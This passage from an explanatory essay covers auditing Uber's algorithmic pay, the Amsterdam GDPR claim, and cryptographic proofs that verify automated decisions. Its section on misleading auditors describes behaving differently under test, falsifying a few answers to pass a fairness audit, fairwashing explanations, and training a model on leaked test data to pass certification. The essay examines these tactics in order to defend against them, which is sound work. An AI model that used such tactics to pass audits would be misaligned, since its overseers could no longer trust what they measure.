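Some people who cited the study dropped its qualifications. The BBC reported a rise in commission from 25% to 29% without mentioning that 29% is the median. Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber's algorithmic pay systems* described 93 of 114 long-serving drivers as "82% of UK drivers". It also reported that commissions "often" exceed 50%, whereas the paper found this on some trips. These differences matter because Worker Info Exchange, the researchers' partner, now leads the case against Uber. The researchers published their code and data, so critics can check the analysis. Outside academics couldn't do that with some of the studies Uber commissioned.

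### Audits with receipts and screenshots

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's right of access, so American researchers have had to find other ways to get data. Dana Calacci and colleagues worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to build FairFare, a tool that collects drivers' trip records to estimate take rates. According to Binns and colleagues, FairFare influenced the Colorado law that now requires platforms to show how each fare was split.

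Calacci had earlier worked with people who deliver groceries for Shipt, an American app that had replaced its published pay formula with an undisclosed one. The workers texted in screenshots of their pay receipts, and a program extracted the figures and compared the new pay with the old. About two in five contributors had lost pay, while others had gained. As in London, the average did not show these differences.

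In spring 2026 the American magazine Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts for the same trips. Volunteers in Portland, Oregon, requested rides until the app matched them with drivers from a cooperating union. The magazine found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and nearly 50% of the fare, according to WSLS (2026), a local television station.

Uber replied in *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that its American take rate is around 20% after insurance costs. For example, if a passenger pays $20 and the driver gets $11, the platform keeps 45%, but its share falls to 25% if $4 of the fare pays for insurance. In the states that Uber listed, insurance accounted for between 14% and 31% of the average fare.

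Uber's other objection is to the test's design. A driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the passenger, and the volunteers and drivers were only a few feet apart, so the test recorded unusually low pay and unusually high take rates. That is a good criticism, but outsiders can't work out how large the effect was, because Uber's statement contains no trip records.

Uber also complained that the magazine had shared only partial data, without the request times needed to match it to Uber's records. The Oxford researchers had a similar problem with Uber's files, which had no trip numbers.

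| Audit | Source of the data | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues, UK | Access requests | 258 drivers, 1.5 million trips | Lower hourly pay, longer waits, variable take rates |
| FairFare, US | Drivers' account records | 45 drivers, about 76,000 trips | Estimates of take rates, which organisers used in arguing for Colorado's law |
| Shipt calculator, US | Screenshots of pay receipts | Fewer than 200 workers, several thousand receipts | About two in five lost pay under the new formula |
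| Consumer Reports, US | Matched receipts from riders and drivers | 12 in-person tests in one city | Platforms kept 43% to nearly 50% before insurance |

Access requests produced records of by far the most trips, and those records came directly from Uber's systems. Receipts are quicker to collect and don't require the company's cooperation, but they contain only what the app displays.

### Does Uber pay drivers different amounts for the same trip?

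Drivers backing the 2026 claim against Uber say the app offered two people the same job at the same time, one for £23 and the other for £27. They suspect that the software learns how little each driver will accept, but Uber denies using drivers' past choices to personalise pay.

The American legal scholar Veena Dubal calls the wider practice "algorithmic wage discrimination". She means using detailed data, including data on individual behaviour, to pay people different and changing hourly wages for broadly similar work. Dubal argues that workers paid this way cannot know what their labour is worth or plan their income, and she wants legislators to ban the practice. She has also compared it to gambling, because drivers keep accepting trips in the hope that the next one will pay better.

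Platforms can reasonably answer part of Dubal's objection. Under a fixed rate per mile, drivers earn nothing for a long drive to the passenger, and higher pay at busy times brings drivers to where people are waiting. Pay that varies for these reasons can be fairer to drivers than a fixed rate. The objection is harder to answer if two drivers could do the same trip from the same place and one is offered less because of her past choices.

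#### Why paired offers don't settle it

The driver who saw £27 may have been farther away. If the extra distance took eight minutes and the software added 50 pence for each minute, that would account for the whole £4.

More Perfect Union's *We Put 7 Uber Drivers in One Room* (2025) removed most of that difference. The American campaign group had seven drivers open their apps together and reported that both Uber and Lyft offered them different amounts for the same ride. But Uber has explained that its prices for riders can change within seconds, and that two phones side by side may report slightly different locations. Both factors could also affect drivers' offers. The software might also raise an offer after the first driver has ignored it. And people are more likely to publish offers that differ than offers that match.

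#### Why trip records don't settle it

The Oxford study's data on 1.5 million trips show what each driver earned for a completed trip, but not what the software would have offered another driver for the same trip.

Binns and colleagues found that the drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of their offers. The software might have rewarded them for accepting, or they might have accepted more because their offers were better.

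#### What would settle it

Uber could answer the question with a log of every offer for a sample of trips, including the refused ones. The log would need to contain:

- a trip number shared by all the drivers who received the offer, and the order in which they received it
- the time to the second, each driver's location and the estimated time to the passenger
- the amount offered
- every piece of data about the driver that went into the calculation.

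A better test would be for Uber to rerun old offers, changing only the driver's acceptance history. If the amount offered never changed, Uber's denial that this history affects the amount would be correct for those offers. Cryptographic methods might let Uber prove this without revealing its formula.

Drivers could also run an experiment in pairs. A coin toss would decide which driver in each pair accepts nearly every offer for a month and which refuses half. Each pair would then sit side by side and record the offers they both receive for the same trips. If acceptance history makes no difference, then in 200 cases where the amounts differ, the choosier driver should get the higher offer about 100 times. If it happened 130 times, luck would be a very poor explanation, because chance alone would produce a result at least that high less than once in ten thousand experiments. The drivers would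 need a way to recognise that two offers were for the same trip, and they would learn only about the effect of acceptance history in one place and one month.

#### Different pay without personal prices

Suppose Uber's denial is accurate, and the software would offer any driver in the same place €10 for one half-hour trip and €16 for another. Samira accepts almost every trip, while Piotr refuses anything below €12. If the software sends the €10 trips to Samira because she will take them, she earns much less per hour than Piotr, even though no price depends on her history.

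Uber's chief executive has told investors that the focus is on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He might mean personalised prices, or only better matching of trips to drivers. Either could have the same effect on Samira's weekly income, so a test of prices alone would miss part of what worries drivers.

### The collective claim in Amsterdam

The dispute over pay is now before the Amsterdam District Court, in a collective claim by the foundation WIE International that became public on 2 September 2026. The foundation had sent Uber a formal warning letter in November 2025. After that letter, the European Trade Union Confederation asked unions to help collect more drivers' data, in an invitation titled *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025).

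The defendants are Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and its American parent, Uber Technologies Inc. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers who have completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The foundation's sign-up page, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, also invites drivers from the rest of the EU, but the summons covers only those seven countries.

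#### What the foundation argues

WIE International makes three main accusations in the summons:

- Uber's software sets pay and allocates trips without human involvement, which breaches Article 22 of the GDPR.
- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis, and told drivers too little about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023.

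The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million over such transfers in 2024. Its €825 million fine in 2026 concerned deactivations, which leaves open whether automated pay is lawful. The 2023 appeal ruling gives the foundation better support. The Amsterdam judges held that Uber's pay and matching decisions, taken together, significantly affected drivers.

Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). Uber could argue that automated pricing is necessary for its contracts with drivers, since no employee could price a trip in the few seconds a passenger will wait. The foundation could reply that a published rate per mile and minute would price trips just as quickly without a model trained on drivers' behaviour.

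#### What it wants

The foundation asks the court to stop the disputed practices and make Uber destroy the personal data it used for its pay models. It also wants compensation for lost income and for distress, and the profit Uber made from the data.

Oxera's economists used drivers' trip records to estimate lost income. In the British sample, 66.7% of drivers had lost income, averaging £5,337 a year. In the Dutch sample, 48% had lost income, averaging €7,508. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* adds that these drivers' hourly pay fell in real terms, by £3.44 in the British sample and €7.15 in the Dutch one.

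These averages cover only the drivers who lost, who made up less than half of the Dutch sample. Even if none of the others gained, the average loss across the whole Dutch sample would be about €3,600, and any gains would reduce it. Drivers who lost may still deserve compensation, but multiplying €7,508 by the number of drivers in the class would greatly overstate the damage.

Compensation for distress raises a different problem, because distress varies from person to person. *Ontvankelijkheid bij collectieve schadevergoedingsactie wegens privacyschendingen van internetgebruikers* (2025) discusses another Dutch case, in which the claimant wanted €500 for each of ten million internet users. The drivers' claim covers a narrower group and a more concrete grievance, but a driver whose income rose may have felt no distress.

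#### Who pays for the case

Innsworth Capital, a company that finances lawsuits for a share of the proceeds, is funding the claim. Drivers pay nothing if the claim fails. If it succeeds, the foundation will ask the court to make Uber pay the funder. If the court does not do so, WIE International's *Participation Agreement* allows the funder to recover its costs from drivers' compensation and take a success fee of up to 25%, or 22.5% from union members. A driver awarded €7,508 could pay a fee of up to €1,877, plus a share of the costs.

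That is a lot to give up, but few drivers could afford economists and years of litigation themselves. The agreement also lets the foundation settle on their behalf. A funder may prefer an early payment to a long fight for access to the algorithm, so drivers who mainly want an explanation have reason to look closely at the terms of any settlement.

#### Where the case stands

The case is at its first stage, and the court has not yet ruled on whether Uber broke the law. Once a Dutch collective claim is in the public register, other organisations normally have three months to bring a competing one. Here, that period ends around the beginning of December 2026 unless the court extends it. The judges must then decide whether the foundation may represent the drivers.

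People who live in the Netherlands are normally part of such a claim unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. But the GDPR lets organisations claim compensation for people who have given them a mandate, and the participation agreement includes such a mandate. Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) discusses a Dutch claim against Amazon that raised the question of how the Dutch rules and the GDPR fit together.

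### Who has to prove what?

The foundation has to prove its case, but Uber holds most of the evidence. The GDPR eases this problem for some issues. A controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles, so Uber should have to identify its legal basis for training algorithms on drivers' data. If it relies on an exception to Article 22, it should have to show that the exception applies. In 2023, the Amsterdam appeal judges similarly expected Uber to support its claim that employees had made the deactivation decisions.

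Compensation is harder to obtain because drivers have to show that Uber broke the law, that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it. A driver can use her records to prove that she earned £3 an hour less after the change, but Uber can blame more drivers or lower demand. Oxera's figures will matter only if the court accepts the firm's estimate of what drivers would have earned without the unlawful practices.

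The dates on which Uber introduced dynamic pay in each city could help outsiders estimate its effect on drivers' pay. Suppose average hourly pay fell by £3 in London in spring 2023, but by £1 in a city that still used the old system. If pay would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both cities, about £2 of London's fall would be due to the new system. Binns and colleagues could not make this comparison reliably because Uber had not published exact dates for each region. The company must have them, along with the number of drivers logged in and the trips that passengers requested.

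A Dutch court can order early disclosure of such evidence. Chambers reports that a court did so in a collective claim against the carmaker Renault, before the company had filed its defence, so that both sides could prepare their arguments from the same information. Dutch judges can also draw their own conclusions if a party withholds information without a good reason.

Uber could object that some of this material is confidential, and it may be right about its current pricing model. It would find it much harder to explain how a competitor would benefit from knowing when Leeds or Rotterdam switched to dynamic pay several years ago. The foundation also has to be careful, because if the court ordered Uber to destroy drivers' data before anyone had calculated their losses, the drivers could lose the evidence they need to be compensated.

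## Can a secret system be checked without being published?

Uber denies that it uses drivers' past choices to personalise their pay. It could support this denial by publishing its pricing software, but competitors would then have it too. Outsiders can also test the denial without publication. The options below are ordered from least to most access.

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show | Whom others must trust |
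|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | Two drivers got different offers | Why the offers differed | The testers |
| Supervised queries with chosen inputs | Changing the driver's record changes the offer | What happens with inputs nobody tried | The company, to answer from its live software |
| Secure data room | Patterns in real decisions about many drivers | What the software would have done with a different record | The company, to supply complete records |
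| Expert code review under a protective order | Whether the program uses a driver's history | Whether the company ran that version for a given trip | The expert, who can't repeat what they read |
| Full inspection by an authority | How code, records and staff work together | Anything the inspectors lack the time or skill to find | The authority |

Drivers who open their apps side by side are querying the system from outside. If Uber doesn't know who they are, it can't treat them specially, but the drivers can't choose the inputs. Researchers who study social networks often invent users, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that act as invented users on a live platform. An auditor could also invent a rider, but a driver's account needs a real licence, a real car and years of trips. With supervised queries, the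 company runs its own software on driver records the auditor made up.

In a secure data room, researchers analyse the company's records on a controlled computer and take away only approved results. This protects the data but doesn't guarantee that the records are complete.

Special hardware can reduce how much a company and its auditor have to trust each other. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running audits in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the test, and the hardware certifies what ran. Neither side sees the other's material, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

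A protective order lets an expert read the code for one lawsuit only, often on an offline computer that allows no copying. The expert may find that the pay program never reads a driver's acceptance history, which would be stronger evidence than any number of queries. But the teachers' expert in Houston saw some of the code and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

An authority can demand the missing data as well, and a judge who reviews disputed material confidentially can appoint an expert to help. Even then, reading a program doesn't show that the company used it for a particular decision, as Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms*. The company may have changed the software since, and someone can rewrite a log. If the software makes random choices, for instance to try a new pay formula on some drivers, a second run may give a different answer. Kroll and colleagues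 suggest recording the "seed", a small number from which the program derives all its random choices, so that an inspector can replay the decision exactly.

### How many queries does a pay test need?

Paired tests were used to study human decisions before they were applied to algorithms. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Ian Ayres in which buyers all used the same bargaining strategy at car dealers, but the dealers offered women and minorities worse prices than they offered white men.

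Suppose an auditor has supervised access to a platform's pay software. She submits each trip twice, with the same pickup, destination, time and distance to the passenger. One copy has the record of a driver who accepts 95% of offers, and the other that of a driver who accepts 50%. If the software always returned the same pay for the same inputs, a single pair would show whether the record mattered for that trip. On a live system, prices may change between the two queries, and the company may be testing random variations, so a difference within one pair may have another cause.

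Suppose this noise gives the gap between the two offers a standard deviation of 10% of the pay. On a €15 trip, chance would typically move the gap by about €1.50. The auditor is looking for a difference of 2%, or 30 cents, so she can learn almost nothing from one pair. Averaging the gap over *n* pairs reduces its standard deviation to 10% divided by the square root of *n*.

By the usual convention, she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For that, the difference has to be 2.8 times the uncertainty (1.96 for the first requirement plus 0.84 for the second):

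*n* = (2.8 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 14² = 196

She needs 196 pairs, or 392 queries. The uncertainty is then about 0.7%, and she reports an effect if the average gap exceeds 1.4% in either direction. If the noise were twice as large, she would need four times as many pairs.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of trips she needs. If she instead compared the pay of two separate groups of drivers on different trips, and pay varied by 40% from trip to trip, she would need about 6,270 trips in each group to detect the same 2% difference.

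She should toss a coin to decide which record goes first, because otherwise a steady rise in prices would favour the second. She should also spread the pairs over different days and places. If she finds no difference, there may still be an effect smaller than 2%, or the software may pay choosy drivers more on some trips and less on others. She could also miss an effect by altering only the acceptance percentage if the software learns from the list of fares a driver has refused.

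### Is asking questions enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than "black-box" access, which shows the auditor only a system's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see and analyse the model's internal numbers. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material, such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

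One of their objections is that no auditor can try every input. If a pay model uses 50 yes-or-no facts about a driver, there are more than a quadrillion possible records. Suppose the software cut pay by 5% for anyone who had made an access request. An auditor using the 196 pairs would find this only if they thought to vary that fact, but someone reading the list of inputs might notice it in an afternoon.

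Black-box tests also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A pricing model might favour some drivers while a later step evened out the offers, so a test of the final offers would find no bias. If the company removed that step, the bias would appear. When a test finds a difference, it may not show the cause. Kroll and colleagues mention a study in which changing a user's gender changed the adverts for high-paying jobs that the user saw, but the researchers couldn't identify the mechanism.

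According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some force against audits that only read code, but it doesn't justify denying code access to auditors who can also test the system.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing a system through queries, in which the auditor submits inputs and examines the outputs, because they work with any model design, carry less risk of a leak and give evidence about the actual system instead of a description of it. The paper treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

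Later work has looked at the levels of access in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes "grey-box" access, which reveals some internal values, and cites research in which such access exposed weaknesses that black-box sampling had missed. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often only query the leading AI companies' systems, and only if the developer agrees.

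Most of this research concerns large AI models, and some of its techniques would be of little use on a fare formula. But the simpler the model, the more an auditor gains from looking inside it. If pay is a weighted sum, an auditor can answer the drivers' question directly by reading the weight on acceptance history.

### How a company can mislead its auditors

A company that knows which queries come from an auditor can answer them differently. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when software in cars behaved differently during emissions tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam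 adverts. Meta then ran those searches itself and deleted what it found, which made its advert library look cleaner than the service was.

A platform may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an authority tests a platform's fraud software on 200 immigrant drivers and 200 others, and allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the shares flagged in each group. The software flags 24 of the immigrants (12%) and 12 of the others (6%), a gap of 6 points, so the platform should fail. If the platform falsely reports that two of the flagged immigrants were not flagged, the gap falls to 5 points and it passes. Godinot and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company hides one percentage point of unfairness in a balanced test of 400 cases by changing only two answers.

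To guard against false answers, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes comparing the platform's answers with those the auditor would expect from what it already knows. In ride-hailing, drivers' access requests could supply real decisions for this comparison. Suppose the platform gives two false answers in 400 cases, and the authority knows the true outcome in 50 of them, but the platform can't tell which 50. The chance that those 50 include at least one of the false answers is only about 23%.

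Godinot and colleagues propose a method that makes cheating harder by hiding the test from the platform. The platform has to answer 2,000 cases and commit to its answers. The authority then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the platform from knowing which answers were read. The authority still sees only 400 answers, so it learns no more about the model than before.

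Now the platform can't alter only the 400 cases the authority will read. To be 95% sure of passing whichever 400 those are, it has to bring the gap well below the limit. If the 2,000 cases have the same flag rates as before, that takes about 47 false answers, by a rough calculation. The 50 known cases would then catch at least one of them about 70% of the time. Godinot and colleagues found, in their own calculations on three datasets, that hiding the queries often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped much less when one group was very small, because a few changed answers can shift that group's rate a lot.

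Explanations can mislead too. A company can look for simple rules that roughly reproduce its software's decisions, then publish the one that makes it look best, a practice researchers call "fairwashing". Samira's platform could blame a suspension on late pickups, even though a rule about refusing low-paid trips gives nearly the same results.

*ExpProof* (2025) attaches a cryptographic proof to an explanation. The company and its users agree in advance on a method for producing the explanation, such as testing how the model treats cases similar to Samira's and fitting a simple formula to the results. The proof shows that the company applied this method to its real model. This stops the company from choosing a flattering explanation afterwards, though the agreed method can still miss the true reason.

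### Fixing the model in advance

The proof in *ExpProof* depends on knowing which model is the "real" one, and a cryptographic commitment can establish that. The company runs a file and a random key through a public calculation and publishes the resulting short code. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the company can't later produce a different file that matches the code.

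For a driver's pay, their scheme would work like this:

1. On 1 March the platform commits to its pay model and sends the code to a regulator, or prints it in a newspaper.
2. On 10 March it offers Samira €15.60 for a trip. It commits to the inputs it used, including the distance, the demand and her record, and to the result.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model in the first envelope, applied to the inputs in the second, gives the result in the third. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
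4. Samira or her union checks the proof with a public program.
5. If there is still a dispute, a court can order the platform to open the envelopes, and can check that nobody has changed what is inside.

If the platform refuses or says it has lost the key, a court could assume the worst about the contents, as some courts do when a party destroys evidence.

### Proving a payment without showing the formula

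A simple pay formula shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose the platform pays a secret rate per kilometre plus a secret rate per minute, and has committed to both. Some commitments allow people to do arithmetic on the sealed values. Samira's offer is for 10 kilometres and 20 minutes, so she multiplies the sealed kilometre rate by 10 and the sealed minute rate by 20, and adds the results. The sealed total must be her correct pay, although she has seen neither rate. The platform unseals only this total, which is €15.60. If the platform had used lower rates for her, the total would not match her offer.

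Cryptography can't hide what the payments reveal. If Samira's next offer is €8.80 for 5 kilometres and 14 minutes, she has two equations and can work out, through a small-scale form of model extraction, that the rates are €1.06 a kilometre and 25 cents a minute.

Real pay models also contain steps such as caps and cut-offs. For these, the platform turns the calculation into a long list of small equations and commits to the intermediate values. The checker then sets random challenges. The platform can answer them if every equation holds, but almost certainly can't if any equation is false. The platform adds randomness to its answers to keep the values hidden. It can also derive the challenges from its own commitments by a fixed public method, which lets it publish a single proof that anyone can check.

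The same technique can prove general facts about a decision. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a credit score that would have been the same if the person's gender were reversed. A platform could prove that Samira's offer would have been €15.60 whatever her acceptance history. For the offers they covered, such proofs would replace the 196 noisy pairs with an exact answer.

### What do these proofs cost?

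Producing a proof takes far more work than the original calculation, but checking it is quick. For a model made of many decision trees, *ExpProof* took between about 2 and 8.5 minutes to prove each explanation and less than half a second to check it. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) took 343 seconds to prove a measure of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns.

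Researchers have since produced proofs for much larger models. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that an earlier system took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model. In November 2026, Solberg reported in *Sable* a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model that covered 4,096 tokens, or pieces of text, and took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. However, *Sable*'s proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, so the system suits models that are already public.

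The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. FlashProve does hide the model. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token, although by default a proof checks only one token. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve makes the model 70 to 95 times as expensive to run.

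A fare model is probably far smaller than any of these language models, so a platform would find it hard to argue in 2026 that such proofs are impossible. Generating a proof for every offer to every driver could still take a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge auditing makes most sense when an auditor requests it, and that checking a sample can be enough for a large stream of decisions.

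Sampling works well for drivers. Suppose the platform commits to all 600 of Samira's payments in a month, and she then picks 20 at random for it to prove. If it had used the wrong model for 10% of the 600, she would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. The platform has to commit before she chooses, because if it knew her choices first, it could correct those 20 and cheat on the rest.

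### What a valid proof leaves open

A platform can prove that it follows its own rule even if the rule is bad. If its model pays drivers less because they accept nearly every offer, the proof will confirm that Samira's low offer was calculated correctly. Kroll and colleagues likewise point out that verified software can match its specification perfectly even if the specification is unlawful or bad policy. Someone with authority over the rule still has to decide what the rule may take into account.

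A certificate about a model's overall behaviour can also be true but misleading. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied what happens when a company sees the test data before it commits to a model. The company can then train the model on data designed to make it pass. In one experiment, a model could be certified as more than 99% accurate on the auditor's data but was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, since the model did pass the test.

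Luck and colleagues found that six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this. They propose testing the model on fresh data independent of both the model and its training. A platform would have to commit to its fraud model before a union or regulator supplied cases the platform had never seen. The auditor would also need new cases for the next test, because the platform would have learned from the old ones.

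The inputs may also be false. If the platform records Samira's 10-kilometre trip as 8 kilometres, it can still prove that it calculated the pay for 8 kilometres correctly. She can compare the distance with her phone's record, but she has no independent source for the demand figure or for what the platform's map showed. The fraud software that missed the roadworks could have applied its formula perfectly and still raised her score. To get the score corrected, she needs someone who will look at a photograph of the roadworks.
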